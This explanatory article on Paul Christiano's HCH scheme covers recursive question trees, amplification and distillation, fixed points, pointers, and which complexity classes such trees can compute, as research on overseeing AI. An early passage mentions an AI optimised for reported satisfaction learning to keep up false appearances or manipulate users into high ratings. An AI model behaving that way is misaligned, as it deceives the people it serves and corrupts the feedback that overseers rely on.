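# HCH (Humans Consulting HCH): how the scheme works, what it could do, and what it would cost to run

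## What HCH is and why it was proposed

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person works on a question with access to a machine, which answers every query exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. Nobody could build it, because it would require unlimited perfect copies of a person. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed HCH in 2016 as a precise account of what good human judgment would be. Researchers have since treated it as the ideal behind certain methods of training AI.

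### Questions too hard to check

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, which is some measure of how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In a game of Go, a short program can score the result. For labelling images or driving a car, a person can demonstrate the task or judge the attempt. But one person can't set economic policy well alone, or understand enough of the economy to judge how well someone else is doing it. The same is true of managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale".

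One option is to wait for results, but this is slow. An economic policy takes years to show its effects, and in another of the paper's examples, new data on the long-term health of transit systems arrive with a ten-year delay. The usual shortcut is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what people want. For example, user-reported satisfaction might serve as a proxy for long-run benefit to society. But an AI system strongly optimized to raise reported satisfaction may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

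A better signal would be the verdict a person would reach after thinking the whole matter through. No such verdict exists to copy, so someone first has to specify what it would consist of, and HCH is an attempt to do that.

### Hugh and his machine

Christiano published the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016. In 2018 he posted a copy, *Humans Consulting HCH*, on the discussion forum LessWrong under the username paulfchristiano. He imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives the answer Hugh would give if he could consult the machine. In effect, Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is also recursive, because its last letter stands for the whole acronym. Christiano credits the acronym to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

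Suppose a city has two designs for a new transit system and Hugh must say which is better. (The question comes from Christiano and colleagues, who use it to illustrate their training method.) Say Hugh has one day, which is too little to study everything. He asks the machine three things:

- Which design would be more useful?
- Which would cost less in total?
- What could go wrong with each?

Each reply is the one Hugh would have reached after spending a day on that matter alone. He reads the three replies and decides, making his own value judgments, such as how much extra cost a better service is worth or what kinds of risk the city should accept. The copy who compared costs also had the machine, and could have asked separately about construction and maintenance.

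These consultations form a tree with Hugh at the top. H stands for the person at every position in the tree, and a node is one copy of H working on one question for a limited time. Christiano's definition does not state a time limit. Rafael Harth, commenting on LessWrong, pointed out that HCH is a family of procedures that differ in which human is used and how long each copy has to think. The form of the messages also matters. Christiano later distinguished weak HCH, in which nodes exchange only limited text, from strong HCH, in which messages may point to larger stored objects.

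### Enlightened judgment

Christiano wanted HCH to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone can give a question in practice. Adam Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, names two intuitions about this idea. An enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives on a problem, not only the most obvious one, and it should change only if new information comes in. But the idea is still vague, and rewording it as "what she would think if she were wiser" makes it no more precise. HCH defines the judgment by a procedure instead. Given a person, a question and the working conditions, the definition determines what would count as the answer, even though nobody can carry the procedure out.

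Christiano had been looking for a definition of this kind for years. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values through a process that would work them out, instead of writing the values down. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes the 2012 version as a mathematical model of one human brain, placed in a specified environment where it can spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a scoring of outcomes) the brain comes up with. This defines the goal in the way that "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines a number, without making it practical to calculate, so the AI would have to estimate the result. Christiano did not think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought this was the first precise goal that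 would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats.

In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader objected that a person locked up for a hundred years with a moral question might become mentally ill, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. He granted that the person's values might shift, because anyone who wakes up next to an apparently infinite computer will realise that he is in a hypothetical situation, and may then think differently about the moral standing of people in hypotheticals. Another reader thought it was far too much to ask a single person to build a whole society of simulated people while keeping his or her own values from drifting.

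*Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay Christiano wrote before he had the name HCH, defines his considered judgment about a question without requiring centuries of thought. He imagines spending a few days on the question with his ordinary tools (reasoning, programming, experiment and conversation) and an oracle that instantly returns his considered judgment on any other question. For example, how long a flight will take depends on the weather, the crew's competence and congestion at the destination, and the crew's competence depends on each of its members. Knowing the right answers about all of these would help him answer the original question.

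The essay also puts the idea in mathematical terms. Let J be a function from questions to answers, and let R(J) be the function that returns what Christiano would write after his few days if he could call J as often as he liked. R(J) should be at least as good as J, since he can always look up J's answer and improve on it. If J = R(J), further reflection changes nothing, and J expresses his considered judgment. Such a J is called a fixed point, and H consulting J gives the same answers as J itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists, provided that J may answer partly at random.

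HCH is much the same idea without the computer files and the few days. It requires much less of any one mind than the 2012 construction does. Nobody has to stay sane for centuries or found a civilisation, because each copy of H does a limited piece of ordinary work. But HCH relies heavily on the division of labour, since no copy ever does the long thinking that "enlightened" seems to call for.

Christiano acknowledged that there could be more than one fixed point and that some could be bad. His essay on considered judgment describes a possible "virus", an answer that leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question he is working on. This would be a stable but useless fixed point. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, and hoped that H could scrutinise each step closely enough to catch milder ones. When a reader raised the same worry about HCH in 2018, Christiano agreed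 that specifying H does not by itself determine HCH if chains of questions can be endless, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

Another doubt is whether even an adult H would know which questions to ask. A four-year-old would not, so the child's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction. Christiano replies in *Implementing our considered judgment* that adults know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?" and that a few days are enough to make use of the answer. This is more a reason for hope than an argument. He concedes that a wiser version of ourselves might see the adult's efforts as we see the child's, and claims only that our considered judgment is likely to be much wiser than we are.

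So when he called HCH the best specification he had, he was comparing it with few alternatives. Another copy of the HCH post, with slightly different wording, describes it as "a pretty problematic model" that has few competitors so far.

### Three ways to read it

"What can HCH do?" could mean how wise its answers are, what it would cost to build something similar, or what class of problems such a tree could solve. To clarify the question, Shimi asks what kind of thing HCH is supposed to be. He sets aside one natural answer, that HCH explains some phenomenon in the world, because nobody has examples of enlightened judgment to check an explanation against. This leaves three other possible answers.

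As a philosophical abstraction, HCH is a precise substitute for the vague notion of enlightened judgment, meant for aligning a question-answering system with a person. Defending this reading requires saying which intuitions about enlightened judgment matter for that purpose and showing that HCH fits them, so counterexamples can seriously weaken the case for it. Shimi adapts one from Joe Collman, who had made the argument about debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Suppose H is altruistic and cares about consequences. Asked a narrow question, H may decide that a treatment for cancer is the most valuable thing to write down, and write that instead of an answer. That might be admirable, but an enlightened judgment about a question ought to answer it. If the argument is right, a trait that most people would want in H makes HCH a worse substitute for enlightened judgment.

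HCH can also be read as an intermediate alignment scheme, between a pure ideal and a method that an engineer could program. Shimi's example of a pure ideal is coherent extrapolated volition, which identifies what someone truly wants with what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time, and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That ideal gives builders a target but no hint of how to reach it, whereas HCH has a structure they can try to imitate. On this reading, HCH's defenders assume that it would give the right answers. They have to show that a real system can come close to it and still be competitive, meaning not much more expensive or weaker than AI built in other ways. Shimi puts the experiments of Ought, a research organisation that split tasks among people who each saw only a small part, in this category, and warns against judging them by what they reveal about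 alignment. Christiano saw a tension between the two goals, because a cautious H makes the system weaker but makes it easier to expect that the system will serve H's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have both.

The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, comparable to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The instructions to H serve as the program. Researchers would then have to show mathematically which problems the tree can and cannot solve, and what resources it needs. This is difficult because nobody can prove theorems about a human being, and conditions like "cooperative" or "reasonable" are, in Shimi's view, arguably as hard to formalise as human values. Theorists therefore replace H with a Turing machine or an oracle with stated properties. Abram Demski did something similar when he recast HCH as a bounded reflective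 oracle, a formal device that answers questions about what a machine would do if it had access to that same device.

Support for one reading does not by itself support the others. A proof about what a tree of idealised answerers can compute does not show that a tree of people would be wise, and even a wise tree might take far too many resources to imitate.

### Amplification and distillation

HCH was meant to guide a training method with two steps. Amplification makes an answerer more capable by letting a person consult several copies of it. Distillation trains a single model to give this slower team's answers directly, and the new model replaces the old one in the next round. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the cycle as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where A[0] is a simple starting agent and H is the human.

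Evan Hubinger explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that if the model learns by imitating the amplified team, the limit of the process is HCH, a "massive tree of humans". He finds this attractive because everything in the tree comes from people, and designers can choose those people and tell them how to work. He acknowledges that the people might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

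Actual training stops after a finite number of rounds and copies imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the finished agent "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of H. The agent does not keep the tree, and may solve problems quite differently from the people who broke them up. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) presented the method as an idea in its very early stages, with experiments only on toy algorithmic problems. Those experiments used a hand-written program in place of H, so they gave no evidence on whether people can divide up real questions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) still listed the method among many promising proposals for getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models, and noted that researchers had done little empirical work on them.

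## How a question passes through the tree

The tree that amplification and distillation try to imitate has no bottom layer, so it is awkward to describe from the top down. It is easier to start with a person who has no machine and add one layer at a time.

### Building the tree level by level

Let HCH₁(q) be the answer H gives to a question q when he works alone. HCH₂(q) is the answer he gives when he has a machine that returns HCH₁'s answer to anything he asks, so he is consulting copies of himself who have nobody to consult. The general rule is:

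- HCH₁(q) = H's answer to q without a machine
- HCHₙ₊₁(q) = H's answer to q with access to HCHₙ

The other version of paulfchristiano's post introduces HCH in the same order. It starts with a machine that imitates an ordinary person, then makes things "twice as tricky" by giving that person a machine too.

HCHₙ is a tree with n levels, counting H at the top. In a finite tree, H and his machine can give different answers to the same question, because H has one more level to draw on than the machine does. Full HCH has no such gap. Adding a level on top of an endless tree leaves it unchanged, so H consulting HCH is just HCH:

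- HCH(q) = H's answer to q with access to HCH

This is the condition J = R(J) from Christiano's essay on considered judgment, with R standing for one copy's limited work on one question.

Only finite versions of HCH can be built. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives H fifteen minutes per task and allows at most n calls to H in total. HCH is the case where n has no limit. Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation is enough. The equation for full HCH does not provide that guarantee, so Ought considers what happens at each finite n.

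### The settings

Two people could agree on these equations and still have very different trees in mind. They would need to settle five things:

- who H is, including what he knows and what instructions he has
- how long each node may work
- the branching factor b, which is how many subquestions a node may ask
- the number of levels L
- how long a message may be, and whether it may contain anything except text

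The two parameters that Rafael Harth named, the person and the thinking time, are enough to define the infinite tree. It needs no L, and a person with an hour can write only a limited number of questions. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it proposed a finite version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and may ask ten questions.

H is a fixed person at a fixed moment, so every copy starts its question in the same state. It learns about the rest of the tree only through messages. If H doesn't know calculus, no copy knows it at the start. A copy may learn some during its day, but under the weak version, only what it wrote down remains after it replies.

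Copies of H can give different answers to the same question. *Predicting HCH Using Expert Advice* treats H as a random function, which assigns to each question a probability distribution over answers. If H's response depends partly on chance, even two exact copies can differ. Copies predicted by an AI system can also differ because the system doesn't know everything about H. For example, if the system doesn't know Bob's favourite colour, its imitations of him have to guess, and two of them may name different colours where the real Bob would name the same one twice.

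This can spoil a calculation even when each prediction is reasonable. In the essay's example, H answers either 0 to question a and 1 to question b, or the reverse, and the AI can't tell which. H's two answers always add up to 1, but if the AI guesses each one separately, the total is 0 a quarter of the time and 2 another quarter. According to the essay, a team of imitations should still be useful, since people could probably collaborate with slightly different versions of themselves, although this team would differ from the one in the definition.

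The ideal version freezes H whenever he sends a question and restarts him when the reply arrives, so the answer seems instant to him and he can read one reply before he writes his next question. If his hour kept running while his copies worked, each copy would have to finish within that hour, and the copies below would have to finish even sooner. As Ought points out, the whole tree would then have only as much time as the person at the top, which would defeat the purpose.

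Nobody can freeze a real person. Ought considers three ways round this:

- Stop H's clock while he waits. He can go on thinking, so in effect he gets extra time.
- Stop the clock and give the next stretch of work to a different person, who reads the notes so far. Whatever the first person had in mind but didn't write down is lost.
- Make H write a simple program in advance that combines the replies. He then has no chance to think about them.

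Ought prefers to change workers, provided they can leave notes, so an experiment with real people departs from the definition of a node at the start.

### A conjecture in three levels

Vaniver, another commenter under paulfchristiano's post, explains the process with a mathematical conjecture. H can't prove it, but sees that he could with three lemmas (smaller results used as steps in a proof). He asks the machine for each lemma separately. The copy working on the first one may want lemmas of its own, and so on until some copy finds its lemma easy enough to prove directly.

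A small example is the conjecture that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. It is true, and a mathematician wouldn't need help to prove it. H notices that 30 is 2 × 3 × 5, so it is enough to show that 2, 3 and 5 each divide the number. He also factorises n⁵ − n as P = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1) × (n² + 1). He asks a separate question about each of 2, 3 and 5, and includes the formula for P in all three because the copies won't know it otherwise.

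| Node | Question received | Subquestions | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Does 30 always divide n⁵ − n? | A, B, C | Yes, because 2, 3 and 5 all do |
| A | Does 2 always divide P? | None | Yes: n − 1 and n are neighbours, so one is even |
| B | Does 3 always divide P? | None | Yes: n − 1, n and n + 1 are three in a row, so one is a multiple of 3 |
| C | Does 5 always divide P? | Ca, Cb | Yes: Ca and Cb cover every possible remainder |
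| Ca | Does 5 divide P if n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5? | None | Yes: n, n − 1 or n + 1 is a multiple of 5 |
| Cb | Does 5 divide P if n leaves remainder 2 or 3 when divided by 5? | None | Yes: n² leaves remainder 4, so n² + 1 is a multiple of 5 |

The copy working on Cb sees only that question, does a little arithmetic and replies. It hasn't been told about the number 30, the question Ca, or why the remainders 2 and 3 matter. The copy working on C reads the replies to Ca and Cb, checks that they cover all the remainders from 0 to 4, and sends up a proof for 5. The person at the top reads three short proofs and combines them. He doesn't see Ca or Cb unless the copy working on C mentions them.

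A lemma may also turn out to be false. If the conjecture had been about 60, H would probably have asked whether 4 always divides P. The reply would be no, since n = 2 gives 30, which also refutes the conjecture. Vaniver also allows for copies that make no progress. Such a copy can say so, and whoever asked can try splitting the problem another way or report failure in turn.

Because the branches don't communicate, they may prove a commonly used lemma thousands of times. Ought suggests caching, which means saving each answer from H and reusing it when the same question comes up again. This saves work without changing the result, as long as H would give the same answer every time.

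### When the questions stop

Richard Kennaway, also commenting under paulfchristiano's post, could not see how the recursion ends. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, he argued, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same. Kennaway asked what would make a Hugh far down who does answer by himself different from the others, and whether that Hugh would know he is the last. He also asked what anyone would gain if every Hugh above merely relayed that answer.

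The copies can be identical because each one gets a different question. All six people in the example follow the same rule: they answer the question if they can and split it if they can't. The person at the top splits his, while the copy working on A can answer directly.

But this only works if the questions get easier. When H passes his question on unchanged, Vaniver says, the result is "an infinite tower that never does any work". In a finite tree, the question reaches a copy at the bottom who has no machine. That copy answers it and everyone above passes the answer back up, so H at the top gets what he would have written without any machine.

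Kennaway's own solution is that Hugh should ask the machine only about questions "smaller" than his own "in some well-ordered sense". Each question then has a size, and sizes can't keep shrinking forever, just as nobody can count down forever through the positive whole numbers, so every chain of questions must end. H also has time for only a limited number of questions. By a standard result called König's lemma, a tree with finitely many branches at each node and no endless path has finitely many nodes, so HCH is a finite tree for a question of this kind. Leaving chance aside, HCHₙ gives the same answer as HCH once n is large enough, provided that H doesn't behave differently when he learns which level he is on.

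Most questions have no obvious size. "What could go wrong with this transit system?" covers only one design, but it may well take longer to answer than "Which of these two systems is better?" A question can also lead back to itself, as when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggests that each copy could pass down a number showing how far the original question has been divided, or even the full list of questions above it in the tree. A copy that found its own question on the list would know it was going in a circle.

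A budget ends the process without anyone having to judge how big a question is. In Ought's scheme, H gives each subquestion a limit on how many calls to H the copy and everyone below it may use. The reply includes the number of calls they made, and H subtracts that from his own budget. Suppose the conjecture about 30 starts with a budget of ten. The person at the top uses one, then allows two for A, two for B and five for C. A and B use one each. C uses three, one for itself and one each for Ca and Cb. The total is six, so H has four left if he wants to try something else.

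Ought notes that Christiano's own program handles budgets the same way. In that program, a copy that runs out of budget must reply at once, though it can use the reply to ask for more and explain why. Every call uses at least one unit, so the process has to end. It may still end without a useful answer, because if H keeps passing a question on unchanged, the budget shrinks by a unit at each step until the question reaches a copy who can't ask anyone.

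Kennaway also objected that even if the questions do shrink, all you get is "the same answer that unaided Hugh would have got, but faster". This is about right for the divisibility proof. But to match a large tree, an unaided Hugh would need far more time than any real Hugh has, and the point of HCH is to supply the results of that extra time. The stronger objection is that a tree of hurried Hughs might not reach the same answer as one patient Hugh. Whether it would is the question of factored cognition.

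### Several answers that fit the definition

Without a rule that makes chains of questions end, the equation for HCH may have many solutions. If H just relays his question to the machine and reports its reply, the equation reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), which every possible answer satisfies.

Or suppose H asks the machine the same yes-or-no question he was given, then reports the opposite of its answer. Neither a fixed yes nor a fixed no is consistent. The only solution is to answer at random, with a probability p of "yes" that satisfies p = 1 − p, so p is one half. This is why the fixed-point theorem in Christiano's essay needs answers that are partly random. Adding levels doesn't produce a stable answer, because if HCH₁ answers yes, then HCH₂ answers no, HCH₃ answers yes, and so on.

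The "virus" in that essay, a text that makes its readers repeat it, is a more sinister solution. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it calls the same thing a "universal answer". Suppose the machine gives this reply to every question. H asks about construction costs, reads the reply and writes it down as his own answer. The machine has then answered exactly as H would, so the reply fits the definition. But this argument depends on every copy asking the machine something. A copy that already knows the answer has no reason to consult the machine, so it never reads the text. If every chain ends in such a copy, the universal answer can enter the tree only if someone in the tree writes it.

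cousin_it's other example is quieter and perhaps more worrying. HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists, and equally convinced that no one can communicate the proof. Each copy consults the machine, learns that the matter is settled but that nobody can explain it, and passes this on. No copy needs to be brainwashed. It only has to trust a source that appears to have thought about the question for longer than it has, and the belief then rests on nothing except itself.

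Christiano accepted that endless chains of questions leave room for bad solutions, and wrote that he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer". This bears on cousin_it's further question of whether an approximation to HCH would arrive at the right solution. A tree that starts from HCH₁ has a definite answer at every level, or a definite distribution of answers if H is partly random. A model trained only to agree with the equation has no such starting point, and could agree with it perfectly while repeating nonsense.

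### Text, and something more than text

In weak HCH, a copy receives a question in text, replies in text and is gone. Both weak and strong HCH are trees, although some readers have taken this brief exchange to mean that only strong HCH branches and that weak HCH is a chain, with each copy asking one other copy. A chain is the special case in which b is 1. It suits problems like the factorial of 10, which is 10 times the factorial of 9, and so on down. A question like "Should I have laser eye surgery?" divides more naturally into parts such as the risks, the cost and the alternatives, and weak HCH can send each part to a different copy.

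A chain can still do a lot. Ought describes a plain sequence in which each worker gets the original problem, the previous worker's draft and the number of turns remaining. The workers can keep sketching and revising until the budget runs out, provided that each can read the previous worker's notes in the time available. Weak HCH can do the same by having each copy pass its draft down to the next.

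The name "HCH" is also ambiguous. According to Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, many people use it for the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views after asking for corrections to earlier drafts.

Weak HCH is limited by what fits in a message. For example, H can't give a copy a list of a million items to sort, because the list is too long to send. Ought's solution is the pointer, a short label such as #1 that stands for the whole list. A copy that receives a pointer can open it to see part of its contents, or pass it on unopened.

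With pointers, H can sort the list almost without looking at it. He asks one copy to split #1 into halves and gets back #2 and #3. He asks for #2 and #3 in sorted order and gets back #4 and #5. Then he asks a copy to merge those two and returns the resulting pointer, #6, as his reply. The copies that sort the halves do the same with smaller lists, and after about twenty rounds of halving each list has a single item. The copy that merges two lists compares the first item of each, takes the smaller, and asks another copy to merge the rest, which it passes as pointers. Nobody reads more than a few items. H can handle a book in a similar way if he sees the first few sentences along with a pointer to the rest.

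None of these steps changes the original list, and #1 still points to it. Ought reasons that a copy's job is to return whatever would most help the copy that asked. If it could also alter objects that distant copies were using, neither it nor they could easily tell what it should do. Zhu's FAQ says instead that copies in strong HCH communicate directly and both read from and write to a shared external memory. The two descriptions are compatible if "writing" means adding a new object and handing out a pointer to it, but not if it means erasing what another copy wrote.

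Stored objects matter most when the problem needs knowledge that H lacks. cousin_it asked what the tree of ten levels, with ten questions and one day per person, might achieve. Christiano guessed that it was "in the ballpark" of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and conceded that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. No copy would have to become fluent if the knowledge built up in the stored objects. Zhu compares the people in such a system to ants in a colony, each doing a small piece of something that none of them understands, though he is unsure how this would work in detail. Nobody in the exchange described what a copy in the middle of the tree would do during its day.

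### Asking the same copy again

Strong HCH also lets H return to a copy he has already consulted. Suppose the person working on C doesn't follow one step in the proof of Cb. Under weak HCH he would have to start a new copy and explain everything to it in writing, but under strong HCH he has a pointer to the copy that wrote the proof and can ask it about the step.

Ought, which credits this idea to Christiano's post on strong HCH, treats each state of a copy as a separate object. If @1 is a copy that has seen nothing yet, H can send it a question and get back a reply together with @2, which is the same copy after answering. A follow-up to @2 produces another reply and @3. H can then go back to @2 and ask something else, and @2 won't know about the first follow-up. He can also send @2 to another copy, who can then question it.

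A real person's mental state can't be saved and restored, so Ought again lets different workers stand in for one another. Each follow-up goes to a new person, who reads the record of the conversation so far but doesn't know what the earlier worker thought and left unwritten.

A serious objection to copies that persist is that H could give the entire question to one copy and keep telling it to continue. That copy would accumulate weeks of thought, and the work would no longer be divided. The problem is worse in the training method, where H consults a model that may already be more capable than he is. H might then have nothing useful to manage and would just be watching over one model that thinks for much longer than he does. Any argument that this is safe would have to rest on something other than factored cognition.

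One remedy is to tell H not to do it, or to limit how often he may return to the same copy. A strict limit removes part of what strong HCH was meant to add, while a loose one allows the long-running mind that HCH was meant to avoid. Ought's arrangement with stand-ins is less exposed to the problem because each new worker has only a few minutes to read the record. A model that reads faster could get through more of the record in that time, so the time limit would protect less against the problem.

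Pointers make it possible to divide even a single copy's decision about what to do next. In Christiano's scheme of meta-execution, as Ought describes it, each decision in the original tree comes from a separate tree of copies of H, who work out what a person facing the task should do. The task itself stays behind pointers. If it begins with the word "Read", a copy might see only that #1 is a question starting with word #2, that #2 is a word starting with letter #4, and that #4 is "R". This is extremely laborious, but a text that would make H malfunction if he read it whole might be safe to examine in pieces.

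## What an unlimited tree could compute

With pointers, copies of H can sort a list that none of them could read. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger (2020) worked out what such copies could compute together if the tree's size were unlimited. He replaced H with a computer program, so his results apply to HCH as a model of computation. Readers soon disagreed about whether we can learn anything about people or trained models from such theorems.

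### Four classes of problem

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a program needs as the question gets longer. If n is the length of the question, the four classes that matter here are:

- P, the problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that a formula like n² or n³ limits the number of steps
- PSPACE, the problems that some program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes
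- EXP, the problems that some program can solve in exponential time, where the limit is a formula like 2ⁿ or 2^(n²)
- R, the decidable problems, which some program always answers correctly in the end, with no limit on time or memory

When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a limited memory can have only exponentially many arrangements, and a program that returns to an earlier arrangement loops forever.

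Checking that a list is in order is a problem in P. Deciding who can force a win from a given chess position is in EXP but not in P, if the board can be any size and the game can last any number of moves. Some problems are outside even R, and the best known is deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. Nearly all of them believe PSPACE is also larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

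### What the theorems assume

Hubinger borrowed his method from a paper on debate by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who had asked what a debate could settle if the judge were a polynomial-time program. In Hubinger's version, H can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing beyond it. He consults a model M, which training pushes to give the same answers that H gives when he consults M. The training loss, which measures how far M falls short, is

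loss = −E[log of the probability that M gives to the answer H(q, M)]

where E is the average over questions q, and every possible question has some chance of coming up. The loss is zero only when M(q) = H(q, M) for every q, so an optimal M is a fixed point.

M can use unlimited computation. H's running time includes only writing his question and reading the reply, as if M produced the answer in one step. One reader worked out that the proofs need this way of counting. H's own part takes polynomial time, but the answers he relies on may take exponentially more work to produce.

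Hubinger then says that a training method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, there is a strategy for H (in effect, a set of instructions) under which every optimal M answers every question correctly. The strategy can be different for each problem, but it has to work for every optimal M, so it must rule out the bad fixed points that worried cousin_it. H doesn't have to be able to check the answers. He can trust them only if he already knows that M is optimal.

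By this standard, a model that imitates H working alone can solve only problems in P. The same is true of a tree with a fixed number of levels. Each copy has time to ask only polynomially many questions, each of polynomial length, and a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so a single program could do the whole tree's work in polynomial time. The tree can get beyond P only if the number of levels grows with the length of the question.

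### Passing on the whole tape

The proofs use Turing machines. Each has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell, and a short list of possible states. At each step, a fixed rule uses the current state and the symbol under the head to determine which symbol to write there, whether to move the head one cell, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it reaches a state called "accept" or "reject".

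A machine can decide whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s by switching between two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even at the left end of the string. At each step it erases the current digit, switches state if that digit was a 1, and moves right. When it reaches a blank, it accepts if the state is Even and rejects if it is Odd.

To run this machine on the string 101, the top copy writes down the starting position and sends it to copy 1. Each copy carries out one step and sends the result to the next. In the table, "–" stands for an erased cell.

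| Copy | State received | Left of the head | Under the head | Right of the head | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even | nothing | 1 | 01 | Erases, moves right, switches to Odd, asks copy 2 |
| 2 | Odd | – | 0 | 1 | Erases, moves right, stays in Odd, asks copy 3 |
| 3 | Odd | – – | 1 | nothing | Erases, moves right, switches to Even, asks copy 4 |
| 4 | Even | – – – | blank | nothing | Replies "accept" |

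The reply passes back up through all the copies, and H at the top reports that 101 has an even number of 1s, although no copy has counted anything.

We can prove that this always works by induction on the number of steps left. A copy with one step left sees the machine stop and gives the right reply. If copies with k steps left are right, so is a copy with k + 1 steps left, because it performs one step correctly and passes on the reply it receives. The strategy therefore has only one fixed point on the questions that matter. Since a machine for a problem in PSPACE uses a polynomial amount of tape, each message is short enough for H to read and copy. So weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE using only a chain of copies.

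### Asking about one cell at a time

A machine that runs for exponentially many steps may fill an exponentially long tape, which won't fit in a message. Hubinger at first claimed only that weak HCH reaches PSPACE. A commenter on his post then sketched a proof that it reaches EXP. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing such a proof, and he published it as a follow-up.

The commenter suggests that copies ask what symbol was in a certain cell at a certain time, and whether the head was there, so that they never have to send the tape. It is simpler to combine these into one question: "What was in cell x at time t, and if the head was there, what was the state?" The head moves at most one cell per step, so the answer depends only on cells x − 1, x and x + 1 at time t − 1. A copy asks about those three and applies the machine's rule. At time 0, it can read the answer from the original question,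 which every message includes.

Suppose a copy in the example has to say what was in cell 4 at time 3. It asks about cells 3, 4 and 5 at time 2. It learns that the head was over cell 3, which held a 1, that the state was Odd, and that cells 4 and 5 were blank. The rule for a 1 in the state Odd is to erase it, move right and switch to Even. So the copy can answer, without seeing the rest of the tape, that at time 3 cell 4 was still blank, the head was over it and the state was Even.

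This works for EXP because writing a large number takes far less time than counting to it. A machine might run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. The head can't travel further than the number of steps, so the cell numbers are also short. To get a final answer, H can use a machine that returns to cell 1 once it has decided and stays there. The person at the top calculates a time by which the machine must have finished and asks about cell 1 at that time.

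Each copy now asks three questions, and many copies ask the same ones. The question about cell 4 at time 3 produces a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies, but only 16 different questions. For a cell at time 10, the tree has 88,573 copies and only 121 different questions, so caching matters far more here than in the divisibility proof, where it was a convenience.

### Removing the limit on the tape

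Strong HCH doesn't have to break up the tape, because a message can contain pointers to it. In Hubinger's proof, each copy receives the original question, the state, the symbol under the head, and two pointers, one to the tape on the left of the head and one to the tape on the right. Each side is a linked list, in which every item comes with a pointer to the rest.

When copy 2 in the example moves right, it creates a new left-hand list made of an erased cell followed by the old left-hand list. It then opens the right-hand pointer, which gives it the digit 1 and a pointer to the rest of that list. This takes the same amount of work however long the tape is. No copy needs to alter a stored list, so the proof follows Ought's rule against changing objects that others may be using.

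With no limit on the tape, the chain can simulate any Turing machine that eventually stops. Strong HCH can therefore solve every problem in R. When summarising the result, Rohin Shah, who created the Alignment Newsletter, added the condition that nobody can tamper with the pointers.

If the machine never stops, the chain doesn't either, and both "accept" and "reject" satisfy the equation for M. So the proof gives no way to decide whether an arbitrary program will stop.

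### Deep chains and wide trees

Each copy in these proofs does almost nothing, so the total work depends almost entirely on the number of copies. A machine with a hundred cells of memory can count through every pattern of a hundred 0s and 1s, which takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Simulating it by passing the tape from copy to copy would take a chain of at least 2¹⁰⁰ copies. At one second each, they would need about 4 × 10²² years, and extra copies working in parallel wouldn't help, because each copy has to wait for the previous one's message.

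H can solve the same problems with far fewer levels if he asks more than one question. For example, he might be asked whether "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", where x and y can each be true or false. The H at the top asks one copy whether there is a suitable y when x is true, and another whether there is one when x is false. Each copy tries both values of y and finds one that works, so the top H, who needs two yeses, answers yes. If the claim is instead "there is a y such that for every x, x and y differ", the same four combinations at the bottom of the tree lead to the answer no, because no single y differs from both values of x.

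Logicians call "for every" and "there is" quantifiers. A formula with n alternating quantifiers needs n + 1 levels, with 2ⁿ copies at the bottom, each checking one combination. A hundred quantifiers would need 101 levels, with about 1.3 × 10³⁰ copies at the bottom. If the copies at each level could work at once, the answer would take about as long as 101 people working in turn. Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of this kind with only polynomially many quantifiers, so PSPACE never requires an exponentially deep chain.

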